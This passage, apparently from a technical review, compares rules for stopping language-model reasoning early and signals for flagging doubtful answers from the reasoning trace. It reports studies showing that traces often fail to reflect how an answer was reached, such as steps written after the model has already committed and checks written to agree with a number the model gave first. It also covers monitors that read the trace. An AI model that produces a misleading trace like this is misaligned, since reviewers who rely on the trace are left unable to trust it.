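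*H*ⱼ = −Σᵥ *p*ⱼ(*v*) log *p*ⱼ(*v*), *H̄* = (*H*₁ + … + *H*ₘ) / *m*,

where *v* ranges over the vocabulary. The trace ends if *H̄* is at or below a threshold, which they set at 0.15 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on most test sets. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.20 (using natural logarithms) and the model continues. At 0.97 and 0.03 it is 0.13, low enough to stop.

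After the trace ends, the model can keep working on the problem in its answer, and its accuracy depends on doing so. When Yan and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model answer immediately, without this further work, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 38.1 to 17.2 percent. Some of the reasoning that EntroCut cuts from the trace evidently reappears in the answer, although the reported token counts include it.

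Another comparison in the same paper raises doubts about how much the entropy check contributes. With a fixed length limit, the same model reached 37.0 percent accuracy using almost the same number of tokens. The 1.1-point difference from EntroCut is about five answers out of 480. The check helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model more. That model scored 23.8 percent with EntroCut and 21.9 percent with a fixed limit that used 8 percent more tokens.

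### One trajectory and two thresholds

Suppose a user asks how many ways five friends can sit at a round table, counting rotations as the same seating. The right answer is 24. In an invented trace of 2,200 tokens, the model writes "wait" ten times, and each trial answer uses 15 tokens. DEER's rule would run as follows with thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95.

| Check | Tokens written | Trial answer | Confidence | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
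|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 25 | 0.41 | continue | continue |
| 2 | 400 | 120 | 0.58 | continue | continue |
| 3 | 600 | 120 | 0.83 | **stop** | continue |
| 4 | 800 | 120 | 0.74 | | continue |
| 5 | 1,000 | 24 | 0.66 | | continue |
| 6 | 1,200 | 24 | 0.88 | | continue |
| 7 | 1,400 | 24 | 0.93 | | continue |
| 8 | 1,600 | 24 | 0.97 | | **stop** |
| 9 | 1,800 | 24 | 0.98 | | |
| 10 | 2,000 | 24 | 0.99 | | |

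The lower threshold stops at check 3 with the wrong answer, 120, which is the number of ways to seat five people in a row. It saves 1,600 tokens of reasoning and uses 45 on checks, for a net saving of 71 percent. The higher threshold lets the model reason long enough to account for rotations. It stops at check 8 with the right answer, 600 tokens after the answer last changed, for a net saving of 22 percent.

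A threshold of 0.85 would have stopped at check 6 with the right answer and saved 41 percent, but nobody could have known that in advance. The agreement rule has the same problem on this trajectory. With *k* = 3 it stops at check 4 with the wrong answer, 120, and with *k* = 4 it stops at check 8 with the right answer, 24.

### Asking the model whether it has enough

Trial answers are impractical when the answer is an essay or a program. DTSR, the method of Xiang and colleagues, instead has the model grade its own trace. The software pauses the trace when the model writes "Wait", "Alternatively" or a similar phrase at least 64 tokens after the last check. It then puts the question and the reasoning so far into a new prompt and asks the model to score, from 0 to 100, whether the reasoning is sufficient. The software ends the trace only if the score is 100. In one worked example, the first score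 was 75 and the fourth was 100.

Lower thresholds ended traces too soon and reduced accuracy. Since only the top score counts, the scale in effect works as a yes-or-no question.

The separate prompt presents the trace as someone else's work, which seems to help. With this prompt, Xiang and colleagues measured 95.0 percent accuracy on MATH-500 using 2,247 tokens, compared with 94.2 percent using 3,254 tokens when they put the request for a score in the trace itself.

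The separate prompt requires extra computation that isn't included in counts of generated tokens. When a model continues a text, it reuses stored results from the part it has already processed (the KV cache). Nguyen and colleagues point out that a new prompt discards this cache, so the model has to process the whole trace again at each check. In their own tests, they put the question within the trace instead.

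In tests by Xiang and colleagues, DTSR still cut the average wait from 3.1 to 1.9 seconds on MATH-500 and from 8.3 to 6.2 seconds on AMC, a set of competition problems. DEER took 4.2 and 15.6 seconds in the same tests, longer than not stopping early at all, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured time savings of 28 to 40 percent for it. Xiang and colleagues attribute DEER's slowness partly to processing many questions together, because every question had to reach its check before any could continue. Whether a rule that saves tokens also saves time can therefore depend on the deployer's software.

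### Probes on activations

Probes avoid the cost of extra text, and the main choice is what they learn to predict.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the current answer is correct. They divided each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "double-check". A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer in each chunk and compared it with the known solution. The probe takes *e*, the last-layer activations at the chunk's final token, and computes

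*p* = σ(ReLU(*eW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂),

where training sets the *W* and *b* terms, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The software stops once *p* passes a threshold. Many of the best probes did not even need the middle layer, which suggests that the activations carry information about correctness in a simple form.

The scores could also be used as probabilities. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, was at most 0.10 in 21 of 24 combinations of model and test set. But a probe may not work on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on another mathematics set, 0.69 on AIME and 0.56 on logic puzzles. Its calibration error rose to 0.25 on AIME, so a threshold chosen on easy problems would correspond to a different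 chance of being correct on hard ones.

TERMINATOR, by Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), predicts whether the model has already reached its final answer, right or wrong. To create the training labels, a reasoning model searches finished traces for where each one first derives that answer. Tokens before this position are labeled 0 and the rest 1. In the ticket example, the label changes at the end of step 5, where the trace first states 75.

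The classifier is a copy of the model's last transformer block with a small output layer, so it is larger than an ordinary probe. It makes a prediction at every token, and the trace ends when most of the last ten predictions are 1. The majority vote makes the rule less sensitive to any single prediction.

These labels allow an earlier stop than labels based on the last change of answer. If a model derives 75, switches to 80 and then returns to 75, Nagle and colleagues label all reasoning after the first 75 as surplus. That is correct in hindsight, but the classifier has to predict that the model will return to 75.

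Liu and Wang used the stricter labels for their own probe, Learn-to-Stop, which reads the activations sentence by sentence and predicts whether the forced answer has stopped changing. With the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, it saved 17 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 91 to 90 percent. The agreement rule had lowered the same model's accuracy to 55 percent. Learn-to-Stop and TERMINATOR, like the probe of Datta and colleagues, learn from the model's own answers. A deployer could therefore train either on ordinary traffic but could not use it to detect wrong answers.

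*Thought calibration* (2025) adds a way to choose the threshold, using examples similar to the deployer's traffic to limit any loss of performance. In its tests, a probe trained to predict correctness was overconfident on a set that included unsolvable problems.

### Convergence of meaning across steps

Forced answers and probes mostly track the answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, instead look for the point where the reasoning starts to repeat itself. Their method, PUMA, uses a small embedding model *f*, which turns each reasoning step into a vector. They trained it to give similar vectors to steps that restate each other and different vectors to steps that make progress. The redundancy of step *r*ₜ is its highest similarity to any of the previous *k* steps:

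*s*ₜ = max cos(*f*(*r*ⱼ), *f*(*r*ₜ)), for *j* from *t* − *k* to *t* − 1.

By default *k* is 1, so PUMA compares each step only with the one before it and flags the step as repetitive if *s*ₜ exceeds 0.35. PUMA then forces a trial answer at that step and another at the next flagged step. It ends the trace if the two answers match, the first has a confidence above 0.98 (computed as in DEER), and the second's confidence is at most 0.03 lower. A fallback can also end traces of more than 50 steps that keep repeating themselves, if the best trial answer so far had reasonably high confidence.

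Checking only at repeated steps reduces the number of trial answers. Min and colleagues compared stopping rules and included the tokens from trial answers in their totals. On GPQA-Diamond, DEER made one 8-billion-parameter model generate about four times as many tokens as it did with no stopping rule, while PUMA reduced the total by 9 percent.

Min and colleagues also report a slight gain in average accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 58.0 to 60.2 percent, but the whole gain came from two AIME sets with 30 problems each. On the three larger sets, accuracy was unchanged or fell by up to two points.

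### Access, extra tokens and claimed savings

All the savings in this table are the developers' own figures, except the one for DynaSor.

| Rule | Access needed besides control of the string | Extra tokens | Claimed saving in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | None | None | Depends on the limit |
| Answer Convergence | Forced answers | One forced answer per sentence | Over 40% on factual questions |
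| DynaSor | Forced answers | One forced answer per interval | 7–16% (test by DEER's developers) |
| DEER | Text and token probabilities | One trial answer per "Wait" | 19–80% |
| EntroCut | Text and token probabilities | 50–124 per problem | Up to 40% |
| DTSR | Text | One score per check, plus rereading the trace | 29–35% |
| Zhang and colleagues' probe | Activations, known solutions for training | None | Up to 24% |
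| Learn-to-Stop | Activations | None | Up to 48% |
| Thought Calibration | Activations, typical examples | None | Up to 60% on familiar data |
| TERMINATOR | Activations | None | 14–55% |
| PUMA | Text, token probabilities, an embedding model | Two or more trial answers | 26% on average |

The savings in the last column can't be used to rank the rules, because the developers used different models, test sets and length limits, and a higher saving can result from a lower threshold. When Nguyen and colleagues ran ten stopping rules on the same stored traces, none was consistently the best. The access column is more useful for a first selection. A host who can read activations but has no known solutions can train TERMINATOR or Learn-to-Stop. If the serving software exposes only text, the host can use only the fixed limit, the agreement rules or DTSR.

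### Whether to reason at all

A deployer can also decide whether to skip the reasoning before the model writes its first token. To skip it, the software supplies a trace in advance, which is either empty, with the end-of-thinking marker right after the opening marker, or a stock sentence declaring that the thinking is done. The model then goes straight to its answer. Tan and colleagues call the choice between reasoning and skipping "mode selection" and treat it as early stopping at step zero. The checks used to stop reasoning partway also work here in principle. DEER's check, for example, would force an answer after the empty trace and skip the reasoning if confidence in that answer were high enough.

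This is a harder decision, because the trace contains no work on the question yet. Tan and colleagues compared several checks on a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The MATH-500 results show the trade-off:

| Method | Questions answered without a trace | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 0% | 93.0% | 0% |
| DEER's confidence check | 8% | 93.2% | 5% |
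| DynaSor's agreement check | 35% | 89.2% | 27% |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 77% | 82.6% | 57% |
| Never reason | 100% | 78.0% | 81% |

The confidence check was safe but rarely skipped the trace. Asking the model led it to skip the trace on many questions where it needed one. On GPQA-Diamond, skipping the trace on every question cut accuracy from 47.5 to 19.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

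An empty trace doesn't always prevent reasoning, either. With the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model, the output on MATH-500 became 2.5 percent longer and accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model reasoned in the answer instead.

Choosing one stopping point for a whole task may be more practical than choosing one for each question. In tool selection, where Qwen3-4B almost never changed its first answer, a host could skip the trace every time and check a sample of answers for errors. Customers of a closed API can do something similar by choosing a low effort setting for that task.

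## The case for using the trace to flag doubtful answers

Most stopping rules estimate only whether an answer will still change, so a deployer who also wants to know which answers to release needs a separate score for correctness. Deployers usually get this score by running the model eight or ten times on the same question and measuring how often the answers agree. This multiplies the number of tokens generated, when a single trace may already be thousands of tokens long.

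Flagging from the trace avoids most of this extra computation because the model has already generated the trace. The trace shows how long the model worked, how often it hedged and, with enough access, how probable each token was. If these features differ on average between right and wrong answers, a score built from them can help decide which answers to release. This can work even when the trace misdescribes the steps behind an answer, since it may still be longer or contain more hedging when the answer is wrong. Two papers from 2026 report that scores from a single trace ranked answers better than repeated sampling did.

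### Length, hedging and stated confidence

A long trace suggests that the model had trouble with the question. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested trace length and several other signals on seven models. Four were open models with full traces (two from the Qwen3 family and both gpt-oss models). The other three were commercial models that return only summaries of their reasoning (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model answered up to 798 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder, ten-option version of MMLU) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks).

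Across the 21 combinations of model and test set, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.70. It averaged 0.75 on GPQA-Diamond but only 0.65 on BIG-Bench Hard, where it was close to chance for Qwen3-14B (0.52). The mixture of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard may explain the weaker result, since some puzzles need a long trace even when the model makes no mistakes.

Stated confidence is also easy to collect. The model adds a percentage to its answer when prompted, and software extracts it. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.75, but this depended heavily on the model. The AUROC was at least 0.83 on all three sets for gpt-oss-120b and at most 0.67 for Qwen3-4B.

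The new signal in the paper is the hedge-to-verify ratio. It counts the hedging phrases in a trace (*h*), such as "maybe" or "not sure", and the verifying phrases (*v*), such as "let me check" or "substitute back":

HVR = *h* / (*v* + 1).

A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, and one with six hedges and eleven checks scores 0.5. The rationale is that doubt matters less if the model then checks its work.

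Models hedge in different words, so each model needs its own phrase lists. Several language models propose seed words for hedging and verifying. The software then collects phrases of one to three words that occur in at least 9 of 90 sample traces, and an embedding model sorts them by the group of seed words they resemble. Nobody has to mark the sample answers as right or wrong, but the researchers chose the cut-offs for each model by inspection.

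The full SELFDOUBT score adds the ratio to the stated confidence *V*, after putting both on the same scale:

*s* = (μ_H − HVR) / σ_H + (*V* − μ_V) / σ_V,

where μ and σ are the model's average and standard deviation for each signal on the sample traces. Suppose a model's ratio averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its stated confidence averages 85 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points. An answer with a ratio of 2.0 and a stated confidence of 90 percent scores −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. At the default threshold of zero, the deployer would hold it back, even though the model claimed to be surer than usual.

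SELFDOUBT had an average AUROC of 0.79. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how widely they spread in meaning, reached 0.74 with about ten times the compute. But a simpler score that combines trace length and stated confidence reached 0.78, and its difference from SELFDOUBT was not statistically significant across all 21 combinations. A deployer who doesn't want to maintain phrase lists could therefore get most of the benefit from two numbers that are easy to obtain.

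The most practical result is that traces with no hedging, a quarter of the total, led to correct answers 96.1 percent of the time. Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 apparent errors by hand and judged only 8 to be real mistakes, which would raise the figure to 99.4 percent. The raw figure is safer to plan with, because the audit covered only answers that the benchmark had marked wrong, so it could raise the figure but not lower it. The audit also counted 16 ambiguous questions in the model's favour.

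How often this shortcut applies varies widely. Claude's summaries contained no hedging for 53 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent for the full traces of Qwen3-4B and 1 percent for Gemini's summaries. The commercial results indicate that customers of closed APIs can get a useful signal from summaries. But if a provider changed the style of its summaries, the scores would change even if the model reasoned as before. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such changes.

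### Uncertainty in the token probabilities

A model can write confidently at a point where several continuations were almost equally probable. Hosts who can read token probabilities don't have to rely on the wording. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat the trace as a series of measurements and compute three values at every token:

- The entropy is the same measure that EntroCut uses to decide when to stop.
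- The product *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the token that the model wrote, is highest when *p* is 0.5.
- The squared size of the gradient of *p* shows how strongly that probability depends on the exact values of the model's parameters. The researchers use it to estimate how well the training data support the prediction.

They also compute all three values for the eventual answer at each point in the trace, which gives six series. Five numbers summarize each series: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a line fitted to it, and how closely the line fits. They then train a simple classifier to combine these 30 numbers, using answers marked right or wrong.

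On GSM8K, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Uncertainty was mostly higher in traces that led to wrong answers, and it fell less over the course of those traces. Either of the first two measures alone had an AUROC of up to 0.78, so a deployer could probably skip the gradients, which need an extra backward pass through the model for every token.

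The first 300 tokens of the trace were enough for an AUROC of 0.80 with one of the models on GSM8K. If that holds elsewhere, a deployer could abandon a doubtful trace early and start another. The result also suggests that the score partly reflects how hard the question is.

In one example, Qwen3-0.6B had to work out how much more likely one outcome of a die roll was than another. It correctly found probabilities of 50 and 25 percent and considered both the difference and the ratio. It chose the ratio and answered 200 percent, but the expected answer was 25. When it chose the ratio, the signal rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. But the trace also had earlier peaks, so an investigator could not have found the mistake from the peaks alone.

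Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for a single abrupt disturbance instead. Their instability score is

*I*ₜ = JSD(*p*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁) + *H*(*p*ₜ), *S* = maxₜ *I*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the distribution over the most likely next tokens at position *t* and *H* is its entropy. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and 0.69 when they have no token in common. *S* is the highest value anywhere in the text, and computing it requires no answers marked right or wrong.

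On 300 GSM8K problems, the score had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.74 for two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Most of its predictive power seems to come from entropy. With the divergence alone, the AUROC for one of the models fell to 0.52, probably because neighbouring positions in a text usually have different words anyway. These were ordinary chat models limited to 128 new tokens, so the result may not hold for reasoning models with much longer traces.

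### Asking again from the finished trace

Hosts who can force answers have a more direct test. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, take a finished trace, remove the answer that followed it, and force a new one, with the model always choosing the most probable token. This new answer is the last in the answer trajectory, *A*ₙ. The original answer is doubtful if the new one differs from it or has a low probability.

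They illustrate the method with the equation 3(*x* − 2) = 24. In the trace, the model divides by 3 to get *x* − 2 = 8, then adds 2 to get *x* = 10, but it returns 8 by mistake. Nothing in the derivation looks uncertain, so length, hedging and token probabilities might all fail to reveal the error. Asking the model again gives 10, which reveals the mismatch.

In tests with six open models on five math problem sets, the second answer matched the first for 87.6 percent of correct responses but only 24.7 percent of incorrect ones. Random sampling does not account for the mismatches. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a match was about as strong a signal of correctness when the model also chose the most probable token throughout the original response.

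TrAC combines five features of the second answer (whether it matches, plus four measures of its probability) with 27 features of token uncertainty in the original response. A classifier learns the weights from answers marked right or wrong. The table shows average AUROC on the mathematics sets.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the second answer | 0.73 |
| Whether the two answers match | 0.75 |
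| SELFDOUBT | 0.78 |
| Token uncertainty in the original response | 0.79 |
| Match and probability together | 0.83 |
| Agreement among eight samples | 0.88 |
| TrAC | 0.89 |

TrAC's advantage over eight samples is small, but it took only 2 percent longer than a single run, while eight samples took 2.4 times as long. TrAC's classifier was trained on labeled answers, which a simple vote doesn't use. The labels can't fully explain its advantage, though, because an eight-sample method that learned from the same labels reached only 0.87.

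The method is most valuable when all samples agree, because a vote gives every such answer the same score and so cannot rank them. All eight samples agreed in 7,485 cases, and 243 of those answers were still wrong. The match and probability of the second answer ranked the answers in these cases with an AUROC of 0.84.

The same tests are an independent check on SELFDOUBT, which its developers had tried only on multiple-choice questions. It still worked when models had to write out their own answers, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.84 depending on the test set. Yu and colleagues limit their main claims about TrAC to mathematics and describe its results in other domains as mixed.

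### The course of a probe's reading

Probes can also estimate whether an answer is correct, as Zhang and colleagues found when they used one to stop traces early. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether changes in a probe's reading during a trace are more informative than one reading for the whole text. They studied seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mainly to predict harmful responses but also wrong answers on GSM8K and MATH.

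Readings from single tokens jumped around too much to follow. The researchers therefore had the probe keep the highest value seen so far in each dimension *d* of its internal representation:

*z*ₜ[*d*] = max(*z*₁[*d*], …, *z*ₜ[*d*]).

The probe turns *z*ₜ into a probability at every token. A second classifier uses features of the resulting curve, such as its mean, slope and peaks, and how often it crosses that mean.

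A single probe reading detected wrong mathematics answers with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76 on MATH and between 0.31 and 0.76 on GSM8K. Using the shape of the curve as well raised the AUROC by an average of 0.06 on kinds of MATH problem that the second classifier had not seen in training, and by 0.20 on GSM8K when the classifier was trained and tested on problems from that set. Some of the larger gain may come from correcting a probe that ranked answers in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.31 means that the score usually ranks a right answer as more doubtful than a wrong one, and a classifier trained on labeled examples can learn to reverse it.

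The gain often disappeared when the researchers trained the second classifier on one mathematics set and tested it on the other. Five of the seven models showed no improvement in either direction. A deployer would therefore need labeled answers to questions that closely resemble the service's own. Accuracy came close to its peak after only 5 percent of the trace, which is another hint that the signal may partly reflect the question.

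Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, found that irrelevant and repetitive steps in a trace made several methods worse at detecting wrong answers. Their method learns which steps receive little attention when the model writes its answer, and removes similar steps before a detector examines the trace. This improved detection by up to 19 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

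Although much of the text after the commitment boundary is repetition, removing it by stopping early could weaken a flag even when the answer stays the same. Fang and colleagues compared keeping the earliest of several similar steps with keeping the latest. On AIME 2024 problems with Qwen3-8B, errors were easier to detect from the latest steps, which early stopping removes.

### Access and labels

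The AUROC figures below come from different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the signals. The other two columns show which signals a given deployer can use.

| Signal | What the deployer needs | Answers marked right or wrong | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | Token count | No | 0.52–0.83 |
| Stated confidence | Control of the prompt | No | 0.53–0.92 |
| SELFDOUBT | Trace or summary, control of the prompt | No | 0.64–0.91 |
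| Instability score | Token probabilities | No | 0.57–0.78 |
| Uncertainty profile | Token probabilities, gradients for some features | Yes | 0.52–0.81 |
| TrAC | Forced answers, token probabilities | Yes | 0.76–0.94 (averages by test set) |
| Probe trajectory | Activations | Yes | 0.66–0.76 on MATH for a single reading, about 0.06 more with the curve |

Needing labels is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the features of the second answer had an AUROC of 0.74 with 1 percent of the available labels and 0.80 with all of them. Even signals that need no labels to compute need some to set a threshold, unless the deployer is content to hold back a fixed share of answers without knowing how many errors remain.

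### Answers on which the model had not settled

Low-commitment outputs are an obvious target for flagging, but they have no standard definition. A deployer can class an output as low-commitment if its trace switches answers late or repeatedly, has a low forced-answer probability, or reaches the token limit without an answer.

The smoothed answer trajectory *B*₀ … *B*ₙ gives a measure of both kinds of switching. The number of switches is the number of steps *i* where *B*ᵢ ≠ *B*ᵢ₋₁, and the lateness is the position of the last switch divided by *n*. In the ticket example with *k* = 2, the smoothed answer changes once, at step 5 of 7, so the lateness is 0.71. A rule that flagged every switch in the second half of a trace would hold back this answer, even though it is correct.

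As the example shows, switches are hard to use as flags because reasoning helps partly by changing wrong first answers into right ones. On numeric problems, a deployer who flagged every switch by Qwen3-4B would send about three quarters of the model's answers to review. A useful score has to distinguish a single correction from repeated switching.

Some evidence suggests that the timing of instability in a trace helps identify doubtful answers. Chen and colleagues located the point of highest instability in 100 GSM8K traces from a small Llama model. Accuracy was 46 percent when the peak came in the first quarter of the trace and 14 percent when it came in the second half. An early peak may be a correction, while a late one leaves the model little text in which to recover. However, only 14 traces had late peaks, and the instability score tracks token probabilities, which can jump without any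 change of answer.

The closest evidence on repeated flips comes from the probe curves. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that measures of volatility, such as how often the curve crossed its mean, contributed most to predicting wrong answers in mathematics. These curves track the probe's estimate of correctness, which could in principle rise and fall while the model kept the same answer.

Low forced-answer probability has more direct support, since it reached an AUROC of 0.73 on its own in the TrAC tests. A host who already stops traces by confidence will get less from it, because if a rule ends a trace only when confidence passes 0.95, nearly all the resulting answers will have similarly high scores. But the trial answers along the way give the host part of the answer trajectory without extra computation.

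A deployer doesn't need to score a trace that reaches the token limit without an answer, because there is nothing to release. The deployer could force an answer, but should treat it as doubtful by default. Such traces can be common when limits are tight. Grünefeld and colleagues set a limit of 2,048 tokens and, if a reasoning model had not answered by then, added the end-of-thinking marker and allowed 512 more tokens. They still had to drop about 10 percent of the samples from their two reasoning models. Their AUROC figures exclude these samples, which include some of the clearest failures.

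### Models that notice a problem and answer anyway

Sometimes the trace contains an explicit warning that the answer is doubtful. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two open models questions on mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis, each missing information needed to answer it. Another language model judged whether the models recognized in their traces that something was missing and whether they declined to give a definite final answer.

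| Model and method | Trace recognizes the problem | Model declines to answer | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| The same, told to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| The same, after special training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| The same, told to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| The same, after special training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

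When the unmodified models detected that information was missing, they still answered about three times in five. A user who saw only the answer would have had no warning, but a monitor with access to the trace could have flagged the answer. In these tests, a monitor as good as the judge would have raised the share of faulty questions caught from about a fifth to about half. To decide whether such a monitor is worthwhile, a deployer would also need to measure false alarms, because a trace may include doubts about whether a complete question is missing something.

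A prompt instruction closed most of the gap by telling the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information, say so if it did not, and otherwise answer briefly. Customers of closed APIs can try this without seeing the trace, though it lowered accuracy on complete questions by about three points in these tests. In most of the remaining failures, the model doesn't notice that information is missing. Even with the instruction, the distilled DeepSeek model missed the problem in 43.5 percent of cases, and a monitor that searches the trace for remarks about missing information can't catch those.

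The special training, called Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict on whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model judges the question unanswerable, it must immediately stop and decline. The average response to a question with missing information fell from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. Stopping early in this way saves tokens and withholds a bad answer, but the trained models also declined 5 to 8 percent of questions that had all the necessary information.

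### What can follow a flag

The right response depends on why an answer looks doubtful. If the question lacks information, the service should ask the user for it or refuse. Longer reasoning is unlikely to help, since the unmodified models in Gu and colleagues' tests wrote thousands of tokens before answering such questions. A higher token limit is more likely to help when the trace ran into the current one, particularly if its forced answers had started to settle.

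If the second answer from a finished trace differs from the first, one of them may be a slip. The second answer was right in the equation example, but a mismatch alone doesn't show which answer to trust, and Yu and colleagues use it only as a warning. A deployer who wanted to replace the first answer with the second would have to test that separately.

A retry requires generating another full trace, so it makes sense to reserve retries for answers with low scores, as Yu and colleagues suggest. Retrying works best when the error was accidental. All eight samples agreed on 243 wrong answers, which shows that a model can repeat a mistake consistently, and another attempt by the same model would probably not have exposed these errors. A stronger model may do better on those questions, unless it makes the same mistakes. Deployers can check this by running a sample of flagged questions through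 both models before they start routing such questions to the stronger one.

A service that sends doubtful answers to human reviewers can set the threshold by how many answers they have time to check. If it produces 1,000 answers a day and its reviewers can check 200, it can send them the 200 with the lowest scores and release the rest. The scores only have to rank the answers well, but on a day with many hard questions, more than 200 answers could need checking. A service that must not exceed a certain error rate needs a fixed threshold instead, and has to refuse or delay the flagged answers that its reviewers can't get to.

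## The case for judging the answer without the trace

Sceptics recommend that a reviewer who receives a doubtful answer ignore the trace behind it, because a trace does not have to reflect what produced the answer. A model that has already reached a wrong answer can still write careful-looking checks, so a careful-looking trace is poor evidence that the answer is sound.

A sound-looking trace is weaker evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers often come with one too. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and 95 percent of its right answers come with a sound-looking trace. If only 20 percent of its wrong answers do, such a trace raises the chance that an answer is right from 80 to 95 percent. If 80 percent of its wrong answers do, the chance rises only to 83 percent.

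The sceptics' argument applies to reviewers who skim a trace for signs of care. Traces can run to thousands of tokens, so a busy reviewer is more likely to skim than to check every step. The argument doesn't apply to a reviewer who does check every step, because a valid derivation of 75 euros proves the ticket price whether or not the model used it, as long as the derivation ends at the answer the model returned.

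### Comparing internal commitment with the written step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured how closely the text keeps pace with the answer. They studied nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three of them distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, on seven test sets that ranged from mathematics to planning. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the trace into reasoning steps.
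2. At the end of each step, estimate the probability that the model's activations assign to the correct answer. The tool for this is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from inside the network, to see which tokens they already favour.
3. Count the model as committed if that probability is above 0.3.
4. Check whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far.

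A step is aligned if the model is committed and the text has stated the answer, or if neither is true. In the ticket example, the text first states 75 at step 5. If the lens detected 75 at step 4, that step would be a mismatch and the other six would be aligned, for a score of 86 percent.

The average score was 61.9 percent. Scores depended more on the task than on the model, ranging from 4 percent for one model on a planning test to 92 percent for another on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping categories. They classed 58.0 percent as "confabulated" steps, in which the model seems to have committed already and the text continues without changing the probability. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing neighbouring steps lowered it more.

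These figures are weaker evidence about individual answers because the logit lens in this study tracked the probability of the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model eventually gave. If a model settles on a wrong answer at once and never writes the right one, every step counts as aligned. The 61.9 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to wrong answers, which reviewers most need to catch.

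The lens also detects what the model is about to write, which can lag behind what it has already computed. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16 at step 2, while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. At step 3 the model wrote that the minimum was 16, and the probability rose to 1.00. A second method, Patchscopes, which decodes an activation by inserting it into another prompt, agreed with the lens on about 75 percent of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes detected the answer and the lens did not. Li and colleagues therefore treat their alignment scores as lower bounds.

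The label "confabulated" needs similar care, because it applies to any mismatched step where the probability changes by less than 0.02. The probability may be flat because the model committed to an answer much earlier, or because the lens isn't detecting the answer. Gemma 3 27B compresses its output probabilities, and all 5,880 of its mismatches were labeled confabulated. Excluding that model lowers the confabulated share only to 56.5 percent. On MMLU-Pro, however, the answer typically appeared in the text before the lens detected it, which is the opposite of settling early. A closer check of 314 traces found that the probability at confabulated steps averaged 0.85 and the committed answer never changed, so the label does fit many cases.

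A trace can be faithful even if the model settles on its answer early. In a more troubling case from the same study, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option on a physics question a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps, but its written calculation produced a speed that matched none of the options. A reviewer who followed that calculation would have learned little about why the model favoured the correct option.

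### Answers that the text does not support

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it examines whether the returned answer follows from the text. The models count identical items in a string such as "a, a, a". Each model counts reliably up to some length (a median of 50 items across all measurements) and then fails abruptly. Dai and Fan collected 1,728 traces from reasoning models and examined every trace that led to a wrong answer, along with 305 that led to correct answers near or above the model's limit.

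In 434 of the 697 wrong traces (62 percent), the returned number could not be derived from the visible text. Some of these traces described a counting method without doing any counting, and others broke off or contradicted the answer. In 57 of the wrong traces, the model gave a number before counting anything and then wrote checks that agreed with it. Dai and Fan point out that such checks don't test the number, even when they appear to use independent methods, because the same model generates them all.

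Correct answers could be just as unsupported by the trace. Of 80 correct answers above the model's limit, 30 came with no actual count. One model stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it could not verify the total precisely, and answered 198, which was correct.

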